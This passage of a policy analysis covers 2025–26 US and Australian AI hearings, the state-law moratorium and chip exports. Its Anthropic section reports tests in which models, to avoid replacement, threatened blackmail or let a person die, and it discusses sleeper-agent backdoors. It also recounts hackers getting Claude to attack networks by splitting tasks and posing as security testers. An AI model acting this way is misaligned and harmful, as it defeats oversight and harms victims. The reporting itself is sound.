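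A general AI law looked achievable at the time. Two months earlier, the Labor government had published proposals for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI, including the option of a single act covering the whole economy. Labor won re-election in May 2025 and appointed a new industry minister. In its National AI Plan that December, it chose to rely on existing laws instead.

### Australian policy since the national plan

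The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the report. It neither accepted nor rejected the proposed law, but wrote that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and online safety. This is close to what Foster recommended to Canada. The approach avoids duplicate rules, but leaves nobody clearly responsible for a model whose risks span all of those fields.

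The Australian government is spending A$29.8 million over four years on an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators. In its response, the government says that the institute "will not be a regulator". It mentions no power to make a company hand over a model, and the institute's British counterpart has no such power. The government has also promised a "digital duty of care", which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms.

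Copyright owners gained more than the committee's other supporters. The Australian government has ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which the British government favoured until 2026. Australia is discussing licensing and a cheaper way to bring small claims with both industries, but has not yet required anyone to pay.

The response offers much less to people whose Facebook posts trained Meta's models. It says the attorney-general is modernising the Privacy Act, but it does not promise the opt-out that Europeans have. A change already in law will apply from 10 December 2026 to companies that use personal information to make largely automated decisions about people. Their privacy policies, which Meta told the Senate its users do not read, will have to explain what kinds of information and decisions are involved.

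## Sam Altman's return to the Senate and the fight over state AI laws, May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that a heavy-handed system of government approval for AI would be "disastrous". Almost two years earlier, he had proposed a federal licensing agency. Three days after his testimony, House Republicans published a plan for a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.

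Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had blocked the Section 230 bill in 2023, now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. He wanted the hearing to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain", according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Altman testified with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Smith said that Microsoft worked with the other three companies and that each company's success depended on the others. The panel had no outsider, like Gary Marcus or Woodrow Hartzog in 2023, who could challenge what the companies said.

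### What the companies asked for

Most of the requests concerned infrastructure. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman described Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build American data centres, and wrote that "infrastructure is destiny". He did not propose licensing or any other new safety rule. At the hearing he said the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy", so he could think of no better long-term investment for the country than energy.

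Intrator called the process of getting permits for large sites "excruciating". Smith said that Microsoft could usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers took 18 to 24 months. A law overriding the states would not have shortened that delay, the longest he described.

Altman had a financial interest in the energy question. In his opening remarks he said he had worked on Helion, a fusion company, but not that he was a large investor in it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, later asked him in writing how the government could help scale up fusion. He answered that public support for research and pilot projects "can be crucial", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the printed record of the hearing. He did not mention Helion in his answer. He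 could have disclosed his stake in a sentence, although Cantwell had asked about OpenAI's plans and not about his investments.

The witnesses discussed the "diffusion rule", a Biden administration export regulation that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries. President Trump had just confirmed that he would rescind it. Smith said the caps gave 120 countries reason to think they could not rely on American suppliers. He wanted to let even the most advanced chips go to foreign data centres run by trusted providers that met security standards, much as he had proposed in 2023. Su asked for simple rules. Altman preferred a policy of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though he thought the most important work, creating the models, should stay in the United States. All four accepted that national security required some limits.

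The witnesses asked for a single set of national rules. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman what would happen if each state wrote its own. "I think it would be quite bad," he said, because OpenAI would find it very hard to comply with 50 sets of regulation. He asked instead for "one Federal framework that is light touch". When Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed about a patchwork of state laws, no one did.

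Altman did not say what this framework should contain, but he supported several kinds of rule when senators raised them. He told Amy Klobuchar that regulating AI according to risk made "a lot of sense", agreed that people whose likenesses are faked should have legal protection, and told Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that the privacy of conversations with AI would become one of the most important issues in the field. All of these rules concern how people use AI, which is the approach IBM had favoured in 2023.

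### "Disastrous"

Cruz had spent his opening statement attacking European regulation and Biden's executive order on AI, and said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. He later asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised Altman's answer as a rejection of proposals that developers "vet their systems" before release. That summary is too broad, because he was asked about government approval and did not object to testing. The question was also loaded, since hardly anyone would endorse a process described as heavy-handed.

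Cruz's example was also misleading, and none of the witnesses corrected him. He said that SB 1047, a California bill, had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created something like a vehicle licensing office for AI models. But the legislature had passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo audits, but not to get a licence.

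Explaining his answer, Altman said that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and that America would lose influence if its rules on training data were uncompetitive or if it could not build chips and data centres. Only his last point, that regulation might stop companies from building the products people want, had much to do with approval before release. He did not explain why it would be disastrous for the government to test, for example, whether a model could help with biological weapons.

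Altman gave a more concrete example to Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. He said OpenAI staff had a running joke about great new products "not available in the EU", which he blamed on a "long process before a model can go out". Delay hurts users. But the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and they do not require a regulator's approval before release. Other European laws, such as those on privacy, can delay a launch, but those delays are poor evidence about the effects of a safety licence.

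Smith's answer to Cruz showed at least as big a change in position as Altman's. In September 2023 he had wanted advanced models to need a licence before deployment. Now he said, "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", because they would slow innovation. No senator asked either man about his earlier proposal. Klobuchar had attended the 2023 hearings, but most of the senators who had pressed the companies on licensing then, including Blumenthal and Hawley, sat on the Judiciary Committee, not this one.

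Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to challenging Altman. He said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman replied. He added that regulation could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of that "as I've learned more about how the world works."

### Who should write the standards

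Cantwell asked each witness whether the country needed NIST, the federal measurement agency, to set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cruz then said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and Altman told him he was "nervous about standards being set too early". Altman said he was happy for a government body to adopt standards after the industry had worked them out.

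This order is normal for technical standards, such as the protocols that let computers exchange web pages, because everyone gains when products work together. It suits safety standards less well because a developer may prefer an easy test to a hard one. If companies write the tests and the government only adopts them, the companies decide what counts as safe.

Smith made the best case for acting sooner. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether other countries would set their own standards if the United States had none. Smith pointed to privacy. Europe had legislated and Congress had not, he said, and most large American companies now applied practices at home that complied with European law. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he said. By this argument, even a light-touch framework has to include standards that other countries could copy.

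Altman's written answers had been more cautious about regulation than his testimony in 2023, but in 2025 they were warmer. He told Cantwell that NIST could improve the science of testing, give companies a common vocabulary for safety, help reconcile different countries' rules on frontier models, and support standards for AI agents. He also praised OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, as a good model for a voluntary partnership. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had asked at the hearing about independent evaluations "done voluntarily", and Altman, who in 2023 had wanted such audits to be compulsory, agreed that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

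### Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025

| Subject | May and June 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | An agency that licenses the most capable models and can revoke licences | A heavy-handed prior approval process "would be disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release | Standards worked out by industry first, which government may then adopt |
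| Outside testing | Compulsory audits by independent experts | Voluntary testing by outsiders and a government institute |
| State laws | Not among his main proposals | One light-touch federal framework in place of 50 sets of rules |
| Other countries | Global oversight modelled on the IAEA, with American control of chips as leverage | Worldwide use of American chips, models and applications |
| Creators' work | Creators "deserve control"; in writing, a chance to opt out of some training data | Existing copyright law, including fair use |
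| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Licensing meant for systems approaching it | Expected before President Trump leaves office, with no licensing proposed |

The biggest changes are in the first three rows, where duties became voluntary or disappeared. The change on copyright is smaller because OpenAI had already defended training on public material in its 2023 written answers. Marsha Blackburn, who had asked Altman about musicians' consent in 2023, now asked in writing whether the United States should treat intellectual property more as China does. Altman replied that American law, including fair use, had served the country well and should not change.

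### Why the position changed

Altman said in 2023 that licensing was for much more powerful future systems, which reduces the contradiction with his 2025 testimony. Cruz asked about approval for "AI" in general, and someone can oppose that while supporting a licence for a handful of extremely capable models. But Altman did not draw this distinction in 2025, even when Schatz gave him the chance. It is also a weak defence because he said in his written statement that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. If licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, it should have been more urgent in 2025 than in 2023.

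Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was now in power, and Axios (2025) described a dramatic shift on Capitol Hill towards little or no regulation. In 2023 a senator had asked Altman which rules he would write if he were king, but in 2025 Cruz, the chairman, asked him how much damage rules would do. Altman opened by saying he was "very inspired" by Cruz's opening statement, then put aside his prepared remarks to tell a story about learning to program in his attic in St Louis.

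Two of OpenAI's written answers also suggest that it was paying attention to politics. Schatz asked whether the company still held to the voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration and, separately, to those it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI said it "remains committed to fulfilling" the Seoul commitments. On the Biden-era commitments, it avoided saying yes and said only that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development" of AI. The obvious difference between the two sets of commitments is that one was associated with Biden.

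Competition with China came up in almost every exchange. Altman said American models were the best in the world but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". He had already warned in 2023 that an agency might slow American companies until China overtook them. When asked how important DeepSeek was, he said, "Not a huge deal." The Chinese developer's cheap, capable model had alarmed investors that January. Su and Smith put it somewhere between a shock and a minor event. Competition with China may have made Altman's argument more persuasive to senators, but his testimony gives little reason to think DeepSeek changed his mind.

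OpenAI had changed a great deal. ChatGPT now had more than 500 million weekly users, and in March the company had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. It was also reorganising its business, and Altman told Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, that this would "make it possible for us to raise the capital needed". A company that launches products constantly and has promised investors rapid growth loses more from a delay than one with a new chatbot and no plans to train its next model for six months. When Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still meant to support workers who lost their jobs to AI, now that it was removing the cap on investors' profits, the company talked about its mission and made no commitment. While arguing at the hearing that American companies should win on products, Altman acknowledged that "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit".

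OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president and few people in Washington had heard of DeepSeek. So the company was resisting binding rules before the election, as it had in Brussels in 2022. It may still have supported federal licensing at that point, because its main objection to the bill was that such rules should come from the federal government.

The best-supported explanation for Altman's change of position is that OpenAI had more to lose from a licensing system by 2025 and he no longer faced senators who wanted one. Altman said that he had learned more and grown more afraid of overregulation. That may well be sincere, but he gave no example of a safety rule that had done the harm he feared. Fortune pointed out that the hearing was about the race with China, not safety. This explains why he talked about data centres, but not why he called prior approval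 disastrous.

### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of federal pre-emption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Su and Intrator also welcomed a federal approach. Smith came closest to supporting the pause itself, saying that it would give the country time but that the details still needed work. He also wanted the federal government to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews", the only part of his 2023 call for licensing that he kept in this testimony.

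Cruz had compared his approach to a 1998 law that he said had stopped states from taxing the internet for ten years. That moratorium originally lasted three years, and Congress extended it several times. It was much narrower than Cruz's approach, because it covered only certain taxes and left states free to regulate what internet companies did.

On 11 May the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its part of the Republicans' budget bill. One clause barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions for ten years, with exceptions for laws that made AI easier to adopt and for general laws that treated AI like other technology. The clause did not replace the state rules with federal ones. Republicans were evidently working on the idea before the hearing, so the timing does not show that the hearing led to the clause, but Cruz could now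 say that four leading companies wanted national rules. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it.

The companies took different sides on the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Dario Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* on 5 June that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly, and that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. If Altman's forecast was right, the ban would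 have had more than six years left when AGI arrived.

Amodei wanted Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them, and he accepted that such a standard might then pre-empt state laws. Anthropic already published much of this information, so the rule would have been a small burden for it. Even so, it was the only leading developer to campaign publicly against a measure that would have freed it from state regulation.

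The clause had a procedural problem in the Senate, where a budget bill can pass with a simple majority only if its provisions are about spending or revenue. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, and later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund. A state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the ban.

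Blackburn was a particular obstacle, because Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided that they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics objected that this condition could cancel the exceptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the pause from the bill. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

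The vote overstates the opposition, because once Blackburn withdrew her support the clause was going to lose, and its supporters had no reason to go on record voting for it. But it does show that the companies' agreement at the hearing mattered little against opposition from governors, attorneys general and the music industry. Altman and Smith had asked for a single national framework, whereas the House clause would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without creating one.

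### Pre-emption after the vote

Supporters of pre-emption kept trying. In September 2025 Cruz introduced the bill he had promised at the hearing, but it would only let companies apply for waivers from federal rules and left state laws alone. In the autumn House Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. The companies' disagreement also spread to election spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund that supports a single national standard, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

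On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money, the same pressure Cruz had tried to apply. The order also called for a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. A president can direct federal lawyers and attach some conditions to grants, but cannot cancel a state law by order. The task force would have to persuade a judge that each law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

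The 2026 proposals offered defenders of state AI laws more in return for pre-emption. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had earlier written to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), which made it narrower than the 2025 clause. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

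In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI would undergo audits twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates still opposed the 269-page draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have given the companies the national rules they wanted in 2025, along with compulsory audits, which were one of Altman's three rules in 2023 but which OpenAI had since stopped requesting.

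Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. One Senate draft, from the negotiations that stalled that month, combined pre-emption with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied to Cantwell's own framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it was a "unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

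Altman essentially told Lummis this, and it is a reasonable argument for replacing state rules with good federal ones. But as of early December 2026, Congress has not agreed on what the federal rules should be or passed a general law overriding state AI laws. Unless a court blocks them, the state laws already in force, including California's on frontier models, still apply, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

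## Anthropic's national security testimony to the House, 2025

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told a House committee that AI far more capable than any existing system might be about 18 months away. In December, his colleague Logan Graham told another House committee how hackers Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into computer networks. Both men asked Congress to keep advanced chips out of China, a policy that Nvidia opposed and President Trump was loosening.

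### Clark's timetable

Jack Clark testified for Anthropic before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates competition with China but cannot advance bills. The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark compared "powerful AI" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", but he gave the committee no test for deciding when it had arrived.

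Clark was less tentative under questioning, telling Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive," according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). He used the short timetable to argue for a federal law based on transparency and, if that failed, for leaving the states free to act. The Senate rejected the proposed moratorium on state laws six days later.

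Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, mentioned Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenue and asked whether companies should invest in the infrastructure they rely on. Clark gave a longer timetable here, saying people would need to be ready to discuss AI's effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so". By his own forecast, that would be well over a year after powerful AI arrived, but nobody asked him why he treated chips as urgent and not taxes.

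### Blackmail, sleeper agents and losing control

Clark's main example of an AI system acting against its makers' intentions came from Anthropic's tests. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory did similar things when tested, but that nobody had yet seen this outside extreme experiments.

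Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* about machines escaping human control. He asked about another Anthropic experiment, in which a model called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. When Clark began to talk about edge cases, Krishnamoorthi pressed him on whether the answer was yes, and Clark said, "Correct." Clark had said that models "sometimes" behaved this way, and no member asked how often.

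Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because the companies do this research and publish it, increasingly with government help. Dunn then asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular word or phrase triggers harmful behavior. Clark described sleeper agents as a danger of Chinese models and said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for them, to which Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

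Clark argued in writing that the difficulty of finding such faults "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". This conclusion is convenient for a developer. If officials cannot find hidden behaviour by testing a finished model, they have at least as much reason to inspect how the company trained it as to trust the company.

Beall gave the strongest warning about loss of control. He said the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He wanted a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed close, a narrow dialogue with China. When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research, Clark said nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally attempts blackmail.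 Beall called that kind of self-improvement a "very clear red line".

Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's mistake could produce an AI that all of them would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she requested written replies. In his written answers of 10 September, Clark responded to two other Democrats, Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens, but not to her. Members of both parties had treated loss of control as a real possibility at the hearing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

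### The tests of DeepSeek

Anthropic had also tested a model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. Clark reported that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 was about six months behind the best American models on some of the national security tests Anthropic used. R1 also refused only four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated the figures in his reply but didn't mention that the Claude models had answered about half the questions. His written testimony also showed that Claude was far more capable at the dangerous work. On tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80 out of 100, while the new R1 scored about 22. It was fair to criticize DeepSeek's weak safeguards,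 but these scores suggest that a Claude model without safeguards would have been more dangerous.

Anthropic kept the tests private so that developers could not train their models to pass them, but this left the committee relying on one company's unpublished assessment of another. Clark sensibly proposed that the government run its own tests, and he admitted that Anthropic's national security expertise was "limited relative to the federal government".

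### Voluntary tests and government sales

Clark was referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had let it test models under a voluntary agreement since August 2024. Clark stressed that the company kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" them.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early. He said government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. Amodei had asked Congress for mandatory tests in 2023. Clark's plan would have left Congress about six months to pass a law before the date he had given for powerful AI.

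Clark also contradicted himself on whether safety conflicts with speed. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested that it did, Clark answered that Anthropic had seen no trade-off so far and that safer products would sell better, as cars with airbags do. But he later told Khanna that the question of compulsory testing illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

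Much of Clark's written testimony was about selling AI to the government. He wanted agencies to approve "model families" instead of each new version, buy directly from AI laboratories, and in effect give every federal worker an AI assistant. He mentioned that all 18 US intelligence agencies already had Claude models built for national security work. Nobody asked what Anthropic would earn from its recommendations, though Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about conflicts of interest involving staff who had worked for the Biden administration or Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Clark replied that Anthropic's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

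### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Two weeks later the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Amodei to testify. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in its letter cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a newspaper article about the attack. Bloomberg Government reported that the committee also invited Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, and Eddy Zervigon, who ran the encryption company Quantum Xchange. Zervigon came, but Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor.

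Graham testified under oath on 17 December that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a handful of cases. The hackers hid their location, split the work into harmless-looking pieces, and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude, directed by one human operator, had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, roughly as much as a ten-person team would do.

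Graham also described Claude's limits in the attack in his written statement, printed in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He wrote that Claude often made things up, including passwords and successes, so people had to check its results. It also needed human approval at key points and used no fundamentally new methods of attack. Some members paid little attention to these limits. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction". Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, described an attack on American organisations, although Graham had written that the targets were systems of "foreign governments and global companies". Graham did not correct either of them.

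### Detection and delay

Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham pointed to the hackers' resources and methods of concealment. Magaziner said that a request to find weaknesses in a network "ought to be flagged" immediately. Legitimate security staff make the same request every day, however, so a filter that blocked it would also block defenders. A better question would have been how Anthropic checks that someone claiming to be a defender is one.

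Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said automated detection had set off a human investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It did not tell the public until November, and nobody at the hearing asked about the weeks in between.

The committee also learned little about the department it oversees. Brecheen asked which part of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, and Graham said he was not an expert on its components. When Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked how much the department and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, Graham did not know. Amodei might not have known either, but a committee can more easily expect a company's head to find out before the hearing.

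When Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards, Hansen described a voluntary framework Google had published. Magaziner's time ran out, and he did not get Anthropic's view on whether the law should require companies to detect and report misuse of their models.

### How security researchers judged the report

Many security specialists were less impressed than the committee. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. One consultant's verdict, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, was "90% Flex 10% Value". A University of Melbourne article, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed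 out that without them, other victims would be unable to tell they had been attacked. Government agencies had recently published this kind of detail about other Chinese campaigns.

Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given the indicators to organisations with which it had sharing agreements. He also told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), had described an attack "without substantial human intervention". The day after publishing it, the company corrected another exaggeration, that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often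 several per second.

Others thought the case mattered despite these gaps. Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing it but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that AI gave the attackers speed and scale. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones, and suggested they wanted to be seen.

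These critics complained that they could not judge how much AI had contributed to the attack, and Anthropic's warning to Congress depended on that point. None of them showed that the attack had not happened.

### Witness, source and possible defendant

Amodei's 2023 testimony also relied on private evidence, but it was a forecast. A committee can check a company's account of an incident because victims, investigators and other companies also have records of it. The Homeland Security subcommittees could have called a victim or a federal investigator, or asked to see Anthropic's logs in private. Instead, they heard from Anthropic, a competitor and two people who had no part in the investigation.

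Anthropic chose what to publish about the attack and when, and it had an incentive to portray the attacker as very skilled, because that makes a failure of safeguards easier to excuse. Graham wrote that this was "not a story just about Claude" and that every leading developer faced the same threat. Both statements may be true, but they also shift attention from one company's product to the whole industry. He said the hackers had probably chosen Claude for its advanced coding abilities, which acknowledges that Claude was useful to attackers but also promotes the product. His recommendations were mostly for government testing, information sharing and wider use of AI by defenders, and did not include a penalty for a company whose safeguards fail.

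Members had a reason to be gentle with Anthropic. The public might never have heard of the attack if the company had not disclosed it, and companies have less reason to disclose attacks if they expect to be punished for it. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chairing the hearing, thanked Anthropic for its report and told the witnesses they could contact him at any hour. Such gratitude would be less necessary if the law required companies to report serious incidents, because they could then be penalized for staying silent too.

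Other witnesses have since cited AI companies' accounts as evidence. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, testified to the select committee that had heard Clark. His sources included an OpenAI letter and an Anthropic report on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips

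Both Anthropic witnesses said that computing power was the most important input to AI. In written answers, Clark cited a statement by DeepSeek's founder that the company was short of advanced chips. He also cited reports that its attempts to train on Huawei's chips had failed and delayed a new model. Graham argued that the hackers had needed an American model because of American chip controls, and that their use of one let Anthropic catch them. Saade's doubts apply to this argument, since the hackers may have had alternatives. The campaign also showed that a foreign government could use American AI without importing chips.

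Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50 and spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia still wanted foreign developers to write software for American chips, as it had told the Senate in 2023. Mahnken, who supported controls, conceded to the select committee that they would not be enough, because Chinese companies would improve over time.

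This dispute depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. If Clark was right that 2026 and 2027 would be decisive, delaying China by even a year or two could be worth losing customers later. If progress takes decades, Nvidia's warning about a rival industry is much stronger. China's conduct has somewhat weakened Nvidia's argument. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, which suggests they wanted independence from American hardware whether or not Washington allowed sales.

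Nvidia had a clear interest in the Chinese market, which Huang valued at about $50 billion. Anthropic stood to gain if Chinese competitors ran short of chips, and possibly if more chips were left for American buyers. Clark told Krishnamoorthi that every leading AI company had kept underestimating how many chips it needed. But in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A month later, Graham argued for a policy that would reduce this major investor's sales, so commercial advantage alone does not explain Anthropic's position.

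### Chip policy into 2026

The Trump administration moved towards Nvidia's position. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant licences. Clark wrote to Stevens that Anthropic was "very concerned". He said that the H20 had fast memory that mattered for running models, and that it was 20 per cent better at running them than the H100, which the government still restricted. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had raised the same weakness in the controls at the June hearing, and Clark had answered only that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

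On 8 December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The decision dominated part of the Homeland Security hearing nine days later. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, called it "extremely shocking" and linked it to Huang's donations. Magaziner invited anyone in the room to defend it, but nobody did, and nobody from Nvidia was present. Magaziner also called the H200 a "next generation" chip, although Nvidia was already selling a newer one. Graham warned about the effects of chips reaching China, but he did not criticise Trump's decision directly and praised other parts of the administration's AI policy.

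James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, later asked Graham in writing how AI safety should adapt to quantum computing. Graham made three recommendations. The last was stronger export controls, which he called "the single most important structural safeguard we have". In his spoken testimony, he had proposed three immediate steps, the third of which was to equip cyber defenders.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule implementing Trump's decision, under which it would consider H200 sales case by case and cap their volume. Congress was less willing to relax the controls. That same month the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which Beall had recommended in June. The bill would extend export controls to Chinese companies that rent restricted chips through the cloud. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill that would let Congress block chip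 sales to China, as it can with arms sales. However, Congress had already dropped a proposal from the annual defence bill that would have made chip designers offer their products to American buyers first, which would have directly helped companies like Anthropic.

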